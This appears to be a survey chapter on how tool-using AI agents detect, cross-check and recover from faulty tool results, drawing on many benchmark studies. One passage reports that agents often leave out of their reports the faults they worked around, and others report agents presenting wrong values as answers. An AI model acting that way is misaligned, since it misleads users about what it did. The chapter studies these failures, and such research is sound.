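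An experiment compared five methods in 300 trials in working applications, covering 20 goals and three page conditions. Selective checking and constant re-grounding both completed all 60 of their trials without unwanted changes, but selective checking needed only 15 re-groundings, compared with 150 for constant re-grounding. It also reduced the time spent in the agent's loop from 437.5 to 346.7 seconds, though the number of screenshots and the model's token use hardly changed. A method that re-grounded at random completed only 45 of its 60 trials.

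In this test, comparing the two image areas alone did as well as the full system, so the extra records of source and time did not improve the result. Those records do let someone check afterwards what evidence a click was based on.

In a separate experiment, Li and Wang deliberately shifted some of the re-grounded positions. An agent that accepted the new positions unchecked made 18 wrong clicks and completed 78 of 96 trials. With a second check, on the new position, the agent completed all 96 but needed 90 re-groundings instead of 66.

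No image comparison can catch every change. Li and Wang added an identical copy of a button to a page. The original stayed in place in 20 trials and swapped positions with the copy in another 20. The screenshots were byte-for-byte identical, so the selective method clicked every time and was wrong in the 20 trials with a swap. Constant re-grounding found two possible targets and never clicked, so it avoided those 20 errors but also missed 20 correct clicks. As with the cached 45, the evidence was the same in both situations, so a stricter threshold could not have separated them.

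These results come from simple tasks with deliberately introduced faults and a small model, which was too weak for the standard desktop-work benchmark the study also tried. For the identical buttons, Li and Wang suggest using information from outside the screenshot, such as the button's internal identifier, or checking what the click did. Checking afterwards is enough if the agent can undo a wrong click, but the agent needs the identifier before it clicks to place an order or delete something.

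## Checking a result against other sources and tools

An agent that doubts a tool result can check it against a second source. Agreement between the two supports the result only to the extent that their errors are independent. For example, two supplier websites that read from the same database will agree even when the database is outdated.

### What a second source adds

Suppose an agent starts with even odds on a yes-or-no question. It finds two sources, each right 80% of the time, and both give the answer yes. The table applies Bayes' rule to three cases, which differ in how often the second source copies the first instead of finding the answer separately.

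| Second source | Both give yes if yes is true | Both give yes if no is true | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never copies | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 94% |
| Copies half the time | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 86% |
| Always copies | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 80% |

The 0.9 and 0.6 in the middle row are averages. The second source always agrees with the first when it copies, and otherwise gives yes with probability 0.8 if yes is correct and 0.2 if not.

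The first source brings the probability of yes to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. An independent second source multiplies those odds by 4, but one that copies the first source half the time multiplies them by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Three such sources would multiply the odds by 3.4 and four by 5.1, so it takes three or four to match one independent source.

Sources can also share a mistake without copying each other. Two reporters who misread the same confusing table will publish the same wrong figure.

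### Tracing shared origins

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper on agents with long-term memory, gives a strict test of independence. Two items count separately only if both have a known original source and they have no original source in common. An agent usually has to work out the origins from clues, and five questions cover most cases:

1. Do the pages lead back to one origin? The agent can follow links, quotations and phrases such as "according to" until they end. If two reports of a recall both rely on one forum post, they are one source.
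2. Is the text syndicated? A news-agency credit, a shared owner or an identical sentence on both sites suggests that it is.
3. Do the tools read the same index or database? Two search tools may query one index, and a shop's website may read the same cache as its inventory tool.
4. Did similar models write the pages? They may share errors even if neither page copied the other.
5. Is this the same tool again? A repeated call or a reworded query will often return the same mistake.

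Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how common copying is in the news. In 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019, their software matched 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and lacked many of the matching articles. They labelled 150 of the matched pairs with help from an AI assistant. Fifty-two were news-agency stories, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were other syndicated pieces, and nine were press releases or republished articles. The other 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages. A check that looks only for an agency credit would therefore miss more than half of the real copies.

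This kind of matching misses rewritten articles. The software recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that each of three language models rewrote. It worked better to check whether the later article named people, places or organisations that the earlier one did not. This check separated the rewrites from independent reports of the same event almost perfectly, but it identified only 17% of ordinary articles that drew on the same source.

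Pages written by similar models are a particular problem, because the agent may share those models' weaknesses. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested 12 models and found that they accepted a wrong answer more readily if it was a mistake they tended to make themselves. *Grading the Narrators* (2026), which adapts Islamic scholars' methods for grading chains of narrators, does not count a second account as corroboration if it comes from the same model family as the first.

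A second search may depend on the first even if it uses another tool. According to *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026), what a research agent has already read influences its later queries, which documents it opens and when it stops. An agent that has just read that B holds an office should search for "who holds the office", because a search for "B takes office" will mostly return pages that support the claim.

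The text of two pages doesn't always show whether they share a source. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) points out that links, dates and similar wording can all be missing or misleading. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) adds that, as a matter of logic, if the same text could have come from one source or from two, no method that reads only the text can always tell which. An agent that can't trace where two pages got their information should therefore treat their agreement as weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

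### Why a different kind of check is worth more

A different kind of check usually fails for different reasons. Suppose one source has brought the probability of yes to 80%. If another search hit agrees, but such hits copy the first source half the time, the probability would rise to 86%. An independent calculation that agrees would raise it to 90%, even if such calculations were right only 70% of the time. Agreement from the primary record, the entry made by whoever established the fact, would raise it to 99% if that record is independent and right 95% of the time.

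The stock agent could subtract the overnight shipments from yesterday's count, or ask someone to count the shelf. Either check would be more informative than reading the cache again. Recomputing only checks the calculation, though, so it won't reveal missing rows in a table.

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested how much the primary record matters to small search agents. They added paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and left the passage with the true answer in place. They then looked at questions that three agents based on a 7-billion-parameter model had previously answered correctly. With eight copies added, the agents switched to the false answer on 70% to 85% of these questions when they had not found the true passage, and on 25% to 34% when they had. Some of this gap may be because the true passage was easier to find for easier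 questions.

The copies did much of their damage by filling the top search results. The share of runs that found the true passage fell from 53–72% with one copy to 20–31% with eight. Removing near-duplicates from the search results did not help, probably because the copies were worded differently.

### Truth discovery

An agent may have several sources that answer many of the same questions, with no record of how reliable any of them is. Truth-discovery methods estimate the reliability of the sources and the truth of their claims together. They give more weight to claims from reliable sources, and they rate a source as more reliable if its claims seem likely to be true. Each estimate depends on the other, so they start with equal trust in every source and update the two estimates in turn.

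Suppose three sources describe a part, and the manufacturer happens to be right about everything:

| Source | Pack size | Weight | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 10 | 40 g | 5 days |
| Distributor | 10 | 45 g | 7 days |
| Reseller | 5 | 40 g | 9 days |

One round of a simple version has three steps:

1. Score each value by the share of sources that give it. The pack size of 10 and the weight of 40 g each score 2/3, and every delivery time scores 1/3.
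2. Score each source by the average score of its values. The manufacturer gets (2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3, or 0.56. The distributor and the reseller each get 0.44.
3. Score the values again, using the source scores as weights. Five days now gets 0.56/(0.56 + 0.44 + 0.44), or 38%, and the other two delivery times get 31% each.

A majority vote could not choose between three different delivery times. The algorithm picks the manufacturer's figure of five days because the manufacturer agreed with the other sources more often on the other questions.

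If the reseller copies the distributor, both give 10, 45 g and 7 days. The two wrong values each start with a score of 2/3. The manufacturer still gets 0.56, but the distributor and the reseller each get 0.78. After the third step, the score of 45 g has risen from 67% to 74%, and further rounds raise it more. The copying has made both the wrong weight and its source look more reliable. Counting the distributor and the reseller as one source would leave 40 g and 45 g tied, which is the right result because the table gives no good reason to prefer either.

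Researchers have therefore added copy detection to these methods. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) relies on the idea that shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Suppose that two sources are each right 80% of the time and that every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sources are independent, they are both right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.4%. If one always copies the other, these figures are 80% and 20%. Copying therefore makes a shared correct answer only 1.25 times as likely, but a shared mistake 50 times as likely.

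Recognising a shared mistake requires knowing the true value, so the method estimates truth, accuracy and copying in turn. These estimates can still be wrong, as in the example, where the first round makes 45 g look true and the two sources therefore seem to share a correct value. An outside check, such as weighing the part, can correct this. If the part weighs 40 g, the matching 45 g becomes strong evidence of copying, and the shared delivery time deserves less trust too.

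*Data Fusion* (2015) describes a model that considers only direct copying between pairs of sources. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that real copying can be more complex, such as when several sources copy one original or a copy passes through several sites. The methods also need sources that answer many of the same questions. An agent with five pages about a single fact doesn't have enough data for this, but a harness that stores results over months might.

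### Do models count sources or weigh them?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, many models gave extra weight to repeated text, even when it added no new source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) showed this with 13 open models and conflicting tables about invented people, places and organisations. When each table appeared once, most models favoured a government source over a newspaper, and a newspaper over an individual.

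The researchers then set one government source against social media users in different arrangements. Showing one user's table twice made every model prefer it to the government source, with an average shift of 30 points. When two users appeared above a single copy of the table, the models still preferred the government source, and the average shift was only 6 points. The models responded more to the repeated text than to the number of users it came from.

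The evidence on paraphrases is more mixed. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to controversial questions. Paraphrases of one document changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, while different documents changed it in 63% to 68%. When the answer changed, however, it took an average of 1.3 to 1.5 different documents, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases.

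Metales and colleagues tested whether models use information about copying when they have it. They presented 80 false claims about invented people as news reports and recorded how often each model accepted them:

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
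| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The models could not have known that the claims were false, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the useful comparison is between columns. Copies had a large effect on the two small models, but the note had no significant effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected or declined to judge every claim when the note was present.

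Grouping the copies before the model sees them works better for small models. In another test, with false claims inserted into real articles, phi4 accepted 9% of the false claims when shown one report per group of detected copies, down from between 57% and 67%. The share of true claims it accepted also fell by 2.4 percentage points.

Jiao and colleagues tested twelve models on more realistic material. Each model read five pages about an invented subject, all repeating a claim that traced back to one weak source, such as an anonymous post whose author admitted to guessing. Seven models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of 100 cases. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, did so in 5% or fewer.

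A stricter version showed which models were using the links between pages. The researchers made every page neutral in tone and changed only two citations, so that the pages depended on either one origin or two. The table shows, for five of the models, how many of 100 cases each presented as established.

| Model | One shared origin | Two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
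| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

The first three changed their answers a lot when only the links changed. Haiku had done well in the earlier test, probably because it reacted to the origin's admission of guessing and not to every page's dependence on that origin.

A model can also recognise a weak origin but fail to use that knowledge. When asked directly, GPT-4o identified 97 of the 100 weak-origin cases. When it wrote a summary and then answered from the summary alone, it presented 76 of the 100 claims as established. When the summary included its verdict on the origin, it did so for only three. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) similarly reports that research agents could adopt conclusions from documents that models had consistently classified as misleading. A harness that passes findings from one agent to another should therefore also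 pass on the number of independent sources.

The way a harness divides text can also affect which answer a model favours. Liu and colleagues gave four small models the same 160 words from one source, either as a single record or as four. Splitting the words into four records moved the models 10 to 33 percentage points towards the answer the words supported. Merging four separate sources into one record had the opposite effect, by 9 to 32 points. A system that cuts a long page into chunks may therefore give that page extra weight.

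Models differ in how much they respond to being told how reliable a source is. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model followed a wrong source 1.3% of the time when the source was described as 20% reliable and 58.6% of the time when it was described as 90% reliable. For Qwen3-32B, the rate barely changed, from 27.3% to 25.9%. The order of sources can also matter when it shouldn't. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that Llama models put more trust in whichever source came first.

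A single false page can outweigh many true records if it states an answer outright. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave research agents 100 tasks in which two separate chains of business records led to the right answer, but no single record contained it. Adding one ordinary-looking page with a wrong answer reduced the accuracy of four capable models by 66 to 88 percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell from 82% to 16%, even though it retrieved at least one of the true records every time. When it received all the records along with the false page and did not have to search, it answered 91 tasks correctly.

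### When both sources are right

Two sources can disagree even when both are correct. One tool may report 12 parts because it counts only the local warehouse, while another reports 45 because it includes every site. Before treating a difference as a conflict, the agent should check that both results describe the same thing, at the same time and in the same units.

If the user's question is ambiguous, further searching may only produce more support for each of its possible answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) introduced a set of test questions that combines ambiguity with misinformation and irrelevant documents, because these problems need different treatment. A system that discards minority answers may remove false claims, but it may also remove valid answers based on a second meaning of the question.

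Models often choose an answer even when nothing favours it. When Schuster and colleagues showed 13 models two conflicting tables without sources and included the option "Can't be answered", seven of the models gave that option a probability below 3%.

If a fact has changed, counting the pages that give each answer favours the old one. A week after B replaces A in office, most pages will still name A, and those pages were correct when they were written. Sorting the pages by date can reveal the change. Suppose three pages name A and the three newest name B. If the dates were unrelated to the names, this would happen only once in 20 times. The pattern is weaker evidence if the three new pages copied one report.

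### When to stop checking

Another check is worth making if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs:

Value of a check = expected loss from deciding now − expected loss from deciding after the check

Suppose one source has brought the probability of yes to 80%, and a wrong decision would cost $100 either way. Deciding now has an expected loss of $20. The table shows what further checks would be worth.

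| Further check | Chance of a wrong decision afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The same source again, with the same result | 20% | $0 |
| One independent source, right 80% of the time | 20% | $0 |
| Two sources, right 80% of the time, each copying the first half the time | 17.6% | $2.40 |
| Two independent sources, right 80% of the time | 10.4% | $9.60 |
| An independent primary record, right 95% of the time | 5% | $15.00 |

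One more source of the same accuracy has no value here because it cannot improve the decision. If it agrees, the agent still chooses yes, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and either choice has an even chance of being wrong. An agent that considered only one check at a time would therefore never start checking. But two more sources together can outvote the first. The agent can stop after the second source if it agrees with the first, because a third could not change the decision, so this plan needs 1.32 checks on average.

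The second source does have value if the agent has a safer option, such as handing the decision to a person at a cost of $25. The agent would do this whenever the two sources disagreed, which would reduce the expected loss from $20 to $12 and make the check worth $8.

If a check uses no resources, its expected value to a perfect reasoner is never negative. Kawada and Kellis used this as a benchmark, which models don't always meet. They found that the same outside evidence could help a weaker model and harm a stronger one, because the stronger model had more correct answers to abandon.

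Agents also tend to stop as soon as they see a direct answer. In the *EchoSpec* tests by Yang and colleagues, Search-R1, an open search agent, made 2.49 searches per question on the original collection and about 1.9 when eight copies of a claim were present. It made almost the same number of searches whether the claim was true or false. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4's searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5 per task after the false page was added, and it found a complete chain of records in 16 tasks instead of 45.

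*DRNOISE* includes a simple model of the risk of stopping a check too early. Suppose an agent needs four more steps to disprove a false claim, has a 20% chance of stopping before each one, and reports the claim if it stops early. It will report the false claim with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Raising its search limit would not help, because it stops before reaching the limit. Forcing it to continue may not be enough either. When Yang and colleagues made Search-R1 take at least three search turns, it still switched to the false answer on 55.5% of the questions it had previously got right.

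Deciding whether to check a result requires an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. The error rate among past results that were checked gives a better estimate than the model's stated confidence. Even a rough estimate helps limit spending on checks, because no check can be worth more than the expected loss from deciding now. If the agent has a well-supported 99% chance of being right and a mistake would cost $50, the expected loss is 50 cents, so the agent should not spend more than that on further checks.

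## Choosing the next step and telling the user

An agent that still doubts a result can retry the call, use another tool, verify the result, ask the user, go ahead with a caveat, or stop. The best choice depends on the kind of fault and on how much harm a wrong step would do.

| Next step | When it suits | Example for the stock agent | When it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | A passing fault, if repeating the call is harmless | The stock lookup timed out | A lasting fault gives the same error or wrong value again |
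| Use another tool | A lasting fault | The inventory service has moved, so the agent queries the warehouse system | The other tool reads the same faulty data |
| Verify | A suspected quiet failure | The agent subtracts overnight shipments from yesterday's count | The agent has no independent evidence |
| Ask | Only a person has the information or can accept the risk | Someone has to look at the shelf | The user knows no more than the agent |
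| Proceed with a caveat | Little doubt remains, or a mistake is easy to undo | The agent drafts an order and marks the count as unconfirmed | The action is costly and irreversible |
| Stop | A lasting fault with no alternative | No system with the stock data is reachable | Another tool would have worked |

When a tool returns an explicit error, retrying once is often an easy way to find out whether the fault is temporary. Suppose 70% of a tool's errors are temporary, and 90% of those clear before the next call. If the retry also fails, the chance that the fault is temporary drops to 19%, so the agent should switch to another tool. Some errors, such as a refused login, are not worth retrying even once.

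A retry is a weak test for a quiet failure, because a lasting one returns the same wrong value again.

### When an action may already have happened

Reading a stock count twice changes nothing, but retrying an action may carry it out twice. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the call times out, with a 40% chance that the payment went through. Paying twice would cost 1,000, and missing the payment would cost 100. The agent can check the payment's status, which costs 1 and gives the right answer 98% of the time.

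| Next step | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Retry without checking | 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 |
| Do nothing | 0.6 × 100 = 60 |
| Check, and retry only if the check finds no payment | 1 + 0.4 × 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 0.02 × 100 = 10.2 |

Most of the remaining cost, 8 out of 10.2, comes from the small chance that the check misses a payment that went through. A retry is worthwhile only if the probability that the first payment went through is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. A check that finds no payment lowers this probability from 40% to 1.3%. If the check were right less than 87% of the time, the probability would stay above 9% even after the check found no payment, so the agent should do nothing regardless of the result.

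Payment records can also lag behind the payments. If the check missed 10% of completed payments for this reason, the expected cost would rise to about 42. A second check a moment later might read the same outdated record, so it is more useful to wait before checking again. The agent could also ask the user to look at their bank account. If the user's time were valued at 5 and their answer always settled the question, asking would be better than relying on the 98% check.

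An idempotency key, a unique identifier for a request, removes most of the risk of paying twice. The harness creates the key before the first call and sends it with the payment request. The service stores the key with the outcome, and if another request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored outcome instead of paying again. A retry therefore pays only if the first attempt failed, which reduces the expected cost of retrying from 400 to nearly zero.

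This works only if the service supports identifiers, still has the old one on record and receives the same one on every retry. If the model writes a new identifier for each attempt, the protection is lost, so the harness should create and store the identifier. Two separate payments of the same amount need different identifiers, or the service will ignore the second.

### How well agents recover

Benchmarks from 2026 show that agents recover much less often from quiet failures than from loud ones. In ToolMaze, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, nine models attempted 400 tasks without faults and with each of four kinds of fault. An agent counted as recovering if it retried successfully after a temporary fault, found another valid route, or stopped when no route existed. The table gives the average recovery rates when the prompt warned agents that tools might fail and suggested what to do.

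| | Passing | Lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | 81% | 38% |
| Quiet | 28% | 18% |

Averaged over passing and lasting faults, the recovery rate was 37 percentage points lower for quiet faults than for loud ones. The gap is smaller for lasting faults because agents recovered poorly even from the loud ones. A passing quiet fault should be easy to fix, since a second call returns the right value, but agents recovered from only 28% of them, which suggests that they seldom realised they needed to call again.

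The warning in the prompt helped some models a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 7% of tasks with a passing quiet fault without the warning and 43% with it, compared with 71% when the tools worked. For passing loud faults, the warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate from 49% to 76%, about the same as with working tools. But Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in runs with faults, so their experiment doesn't show whether it also makes agents reject good tool results.

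In ToolBench-X, a benchmark by Tian and colleagues, all 1,106 tasks have at least one way to recover, yet the best of twelve models solved only 51.3%. After the first failed call, models most often retried the same tool, doing so in 44% to 76% of runs. Both strong and weak models retried often. Tian and colleagues conclude that success depends on whether the response fits the fault.

In one test, five models got another attempt at tasks they had failed, from a sample of 200. A short description of the fault raised overall success by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while ten extra rounds without a description raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5 points. GPT-5.4 mini reached 84% with the description and 52% with the extra rounds. The descriptions came from researchers who had created the faults, whereas a real harness would first need to diagnose the problem.

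Panthi and Abdelfattah did this automatically with the learned rules described earlier. When a result broke a rule, their system left the result in place and added a warning that named the broken rule and listed tools the agent could try next. On 80 ToolMaze tasks with quiet faults, the completion rate rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. In separate tests, the warning had no measurable benefit without the list of tools, and more detail about the fault made no detectable difference.

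This seems to conflict with the ToolBench-X result because the two benchmarks call for different remedies. An agent can fix many ToolBench-X faults by converting a unit or rebuilding a call to the same tool, so a description of the fault suggests the solution. In the harder ToolMaze tasks, the agent often needs a different tool, and the list includes one. Warnings can also do harm. When Panthi and Abdelfattah ran their system on ToolMaze tasks without faults, it rescued some runs and harmed others.

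Agents often fail to switch even when they have already found a suitable alternative. *PlanBench-XL* had agents search a library of 1,665 tools to complete retail tasks, and replaced some of the necessary tools with faulty or misleading ones. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of tasks with no replacements, about 30% when only one route to the answer remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest. The replacements mixed several kinds of fault, so quiet failures alone do not explain the drop. When only the kind of fault varied, every model compared was least accurate with quiet failures.

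After a quiet failure, agents used the false value in a later call 42.2% of the time. In failed runs with replaced tools, 71% of unproductive calls came after the agent had already found a tool that would have helped. Telling agents to keep exploring whenever they tried to finish with a wrong answer, up to five times per task, improved most models by less than 5 points.

The models also gave up in different ways. The table shows how each model's failed runs most often ended when the researchers had replaced tools.

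| Model | Most common ending | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Told the user it could not find the answer | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Kept searching without reaching an answer | 85.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Gave a wrong value | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gave a wrong value | 65.9% |

All of these count as failures on the benchmark, and the models had been told in the prompt that every task was solvable. But GPT-5.4's ending is much less harmful to a user than a wrong value presented as the answer.

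### Stopping too late or too early

Agents can recognise that a source has failed and keep using it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, asked seven agents questions that required combining facts from Wikipedia. The search tool sometimes failed by returning paragraphs about unrelated subjects. The researchers had the agents judge each result in a separate copy of the conversation, so being asked could not affect what they did next.

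The agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. They usually continued until they had used all eight permitted actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of them. When the harness forced it to answer, it was right on 114.

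Giving agents more information did not solve the problem. When the prompt stated the limit of eight actions, three small models waited until the last action to answer. Their scores improved, but when the researchers doubled the limit, the models waited until the sixteenth action and gained nothing from the extra searches. Putting the stopping rule in the prompt only partly worked. Showing the agents a running count of useless results did not make them act on it.

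Agents stopped when the evidence called for it only if the harness forced them to. After five consecutive useless results, the harness removed every option except answering. With this rule, Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate across six patterns of failure and recovery rose from 50% to 60%. The rule counts consecutive results because a useful one suggests that the tool is working again.

Some agents were also slow to switch to a backup. In another test, the researchers added a slower search tool that always worked and told the agents when to use it. Two Qwen3 models switched after the first useless result. Llama 3.1 8B had switched on only 17% of questions by its fourth action, and its success rate was 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked.

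Forcing an answer made sense here because models often remember facts from Wikipedia, and the test scored a missing answer the same as a wrong one. But the stock agent has no memory of this morning's count, so after five useless results it should report that the count is unavailable.

The opposite mistake is to stop or act before finding out enough. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Evidence to Action* with 656 cases in areas such as customer service and healthcare operations. In one example, an agent has to refund a duplicate charge. If it looks up a different charge that happens to have the same amount, the refund may still be correct, but the benchmark counts this as a failure because the agent had no evidence for the refund.

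Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, the best of ten combinations of model and harness, succeeded in 67.2% of cases. It was right 97.7% of the time when it only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, but succeeded in 60.3% of cases when it had to gather the evidence itself and then take one action. Across the models, failures often began with an incomplete investigation or a premature action. Agents that had collected the necessary evidence usually carried out a single action correctly.

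### What to tell the user

An honest report separates what the agent observed, what failed, what it inferred and what it did not check. In the payment example, the agent could report:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Observed | A status check at 14:05 found no payment. The service confirmed a payment at 14:06. |
| Failed | The first payment request, at 14:02, timed out without a confirmation. |
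| Inferred | The first request probably did not go through, so the agent sent the payment again. |
| Not checked | The bank statement, which would show whether the user paid twice. |

Telling the user only that "the invoice is paid" would be true, but would give them no reason to look for a second payment. A general warning that results may contain errors would not help either, because it would apply to every task. The agent should also report faults it worked around. Mittal's experiment showed that agents often leave these out.

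Developers' published rules partly cover how an agent should choose its next step and what it should tell the user. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, including high standards of honesty. It generally favors good judgment over strict rules, but says clear rules make most sense when mistakes are serious enough for predictability to be critical. By that reasoning, a harness could have a fixed rule against resending a payment without checking whether the first attempt went through or using a request identifier. The document also says that Claude may not always behave as intended and that Anthropic will be open about this, for example in the system cards for its models.

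OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the equivalent document for OpenAI's models. An early version, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, told models to treat any instructions in a tool's output as information rather than follow them. This rule protects an agent from instructions on a web page, but it doesn't help the agent decide whether a price on the page is right.

Other parts of the Model Spec are more relevant to doubtful results. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. According to the company's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

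### Requiring evidence before the agent can finish

A harness can also refuse to accept an answer that the tool results don't support. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, calls one such method evidence-carrying termination. It has four steps:

1. Before the run, the developer lists the claims that the answer must contain. For each claim, the list specifies what it must be about, which dates it may cover and which calculations are allowed.
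2. During the run, the harness records every tool result, including where it came from and whether the call succeeded.
3. To finish, the agent submits a certificate that gives the value of each claim, the results that support it and the calculation used.
4. An ordinary program checks that those results exist, came from successful calls and concern the right subject and dates. It then repeats the calculation. If any check fails, the program returns the reason and the agent has to continue.

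If the stock agent claimed that 12 units of part 201 were in stock but cited a result for part 210, the program would reject the certificate. It would also reject a total that did not match the cited numbers.

Liu tested the method in live runs on synthetic database tasks. In 66 runs that started with incomplete evidence, the agent never finished with an unsupported answer. With an existing controller that used a more permissive check, the agent gave unsupported answers in 40 of 66 runs. The stricter method did not reduce the number of supported answers. It produced 97 in 132 runs, compared with 92 for the controller. On average, its runs took about one more turn and cost a quarter of a cent more.

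A language model that read the full record was a less reliable judge. It allowed 18 unsupported answers in 66 runs and held back 21 of 66 runs that already had enough evidence.

The perfect score partly reflects the choice of faults, since Liu designed most of them to break requirements that the program checks. Three kinds of fault that were not in the earlier tests also produced no unsupported answers, but there were only 18 such runs. The method also requires a developer to list the necessary claims in advance, which is easier for a stock query than for an open-ended research question.

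As Liu notes, a certificate shows only that the recorded results support the answer, and those results may be false. The cached count of 45 would pass if it had no date of its own. The developer could require the date of the underlying stock record, but then the agent could finish only if the tool provided that date.

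## Dividing the uncertainty of an answer between the model and its tools

A common way to measure a language model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and see how much the answers differ. For an agent, this method misses source uncertainty if every answer is based on the same tool result. In the stock example, an agent asked ten times would answer each time that there is plenty, because every answer would be based on the same figure of 45.

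Researchers often apply the method to search this way. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025), for instance, puts the retrieved passages in the prompt and draws ten answers, so all ten depend on the same passages. Measures of the model's uncertainty alone also do badly on tasks that need tools. In *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026), small models were confidently wrong 41% of the time on GAIA, a benchmark of such tasks, compared with 15% on reasoning benchmarks. The success of the first round of tool calls affected task success more directly than the model's uncertainty did.

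### Entropy

Counting both kinds of uncertainty requires a measure that can be added up. Entropy is the usual choice. It describes how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Entropy is summed over every possible outcome and measured in bits. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin flip has 1 bit, and a 90/10 split has 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.47 bits. When the outcomes are written answers, researchers often group them by meaning first, so that "treatment 1" and "the first treatment" count as the same answer. Entropy calculated over these groups is called semantic entropy.

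H(y|x) is the entropy that remains in y once x is known. By the chain rule, the entropy of two variables together is the entropy of the first plus the entropy of the second given the first.

### The decomposition

Lymperopoulos and Sarathy use the chain rule to divide up the uncertainty of an agent that makes one tool call. The user's prompt is x, the call is a, the tool result is z and the final answer is y. The derivation has four steps:

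1. Add up the entropies in the order in which the agent produces things: H(a,z,y|x) = H(a|x) + H(z|a,x) + H(y|z,a,x).
2. Add up the same total starting from the answer: H(a,z,y|x) = H(y|x) + H(a|x,y) + H(z|x,y,a).
3. Set the two sums equal and solve for H(y|x).
4. Simplify by assuming that the result depends only on the call, and that the call affects the answer only through the result.

This gives

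H(y|x) = H(y|z,x) + [H(z|a) − H(z|y,a)] + [H(a|x) − H(a|x,y)]

One of their test questions describes a patient and explains that people with diabetes receive treatment 1 and others treatment 2. The model has to send the patient's readings to a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, and then name the treatment. The five terms have these meanings:

- H(y|z,x) is how much the answer varies after the model has read the verdict. Ordinary resampling measures only this term.
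- H(z|a) is how much the verdict varies for the same call, which is the tool's own uncertainty.
- H(a|x) is how much the call varies, for example because the model sometimes copies a reading wrongly.
- H(z|y,a) is how uncertain the verdict remains to someone who sees the call and the answer. The formula subtracts it because variation that never reaches the answer should not count.
- H(a|x,y) is the same correction for the call.

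Strictly, H(z|y,a) should also include x, because "treatment 1" reveals the verdict only to someone who has read the question.

Using the formula requires the tool's entropy, and estimating the model's terms requires access to the probability it assigns to each token (piece of text) it writes. The independence assumption can also fail. A model might detect that it sent the wrong part number and discount the result, in which case the call affects the answer directly.

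The two subtracted terms are very hard to calculate, because they involve probabilities over every text the model might have written. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy therefore propose a shortcut, the strong tool approximation:

H(y|x) ≈ H(y|z,x) + H(z|a)

It applies when the question is hard without the tool and almost obvious with it, and when the answer reveals the tool's result, so that H(z|y,a) is close to zero. The prompt must also contain everything the call needs. The answer then adds little information about the call, so H(a|x) and H(a|x,y) roughly cancel.

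### How well the shortcut predicts errors

Lymperopoulos and Sarathy tested the shortcut with two Llama models and one Mistral model, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wrote 150 questions about iris flowers and 150 about diabetes, all requiring a classifier, and kept 120 of each for evaluation. A third test used 150 yes/no questions and a search system that picked one of the five most similar passages at random, favouring closer matches.

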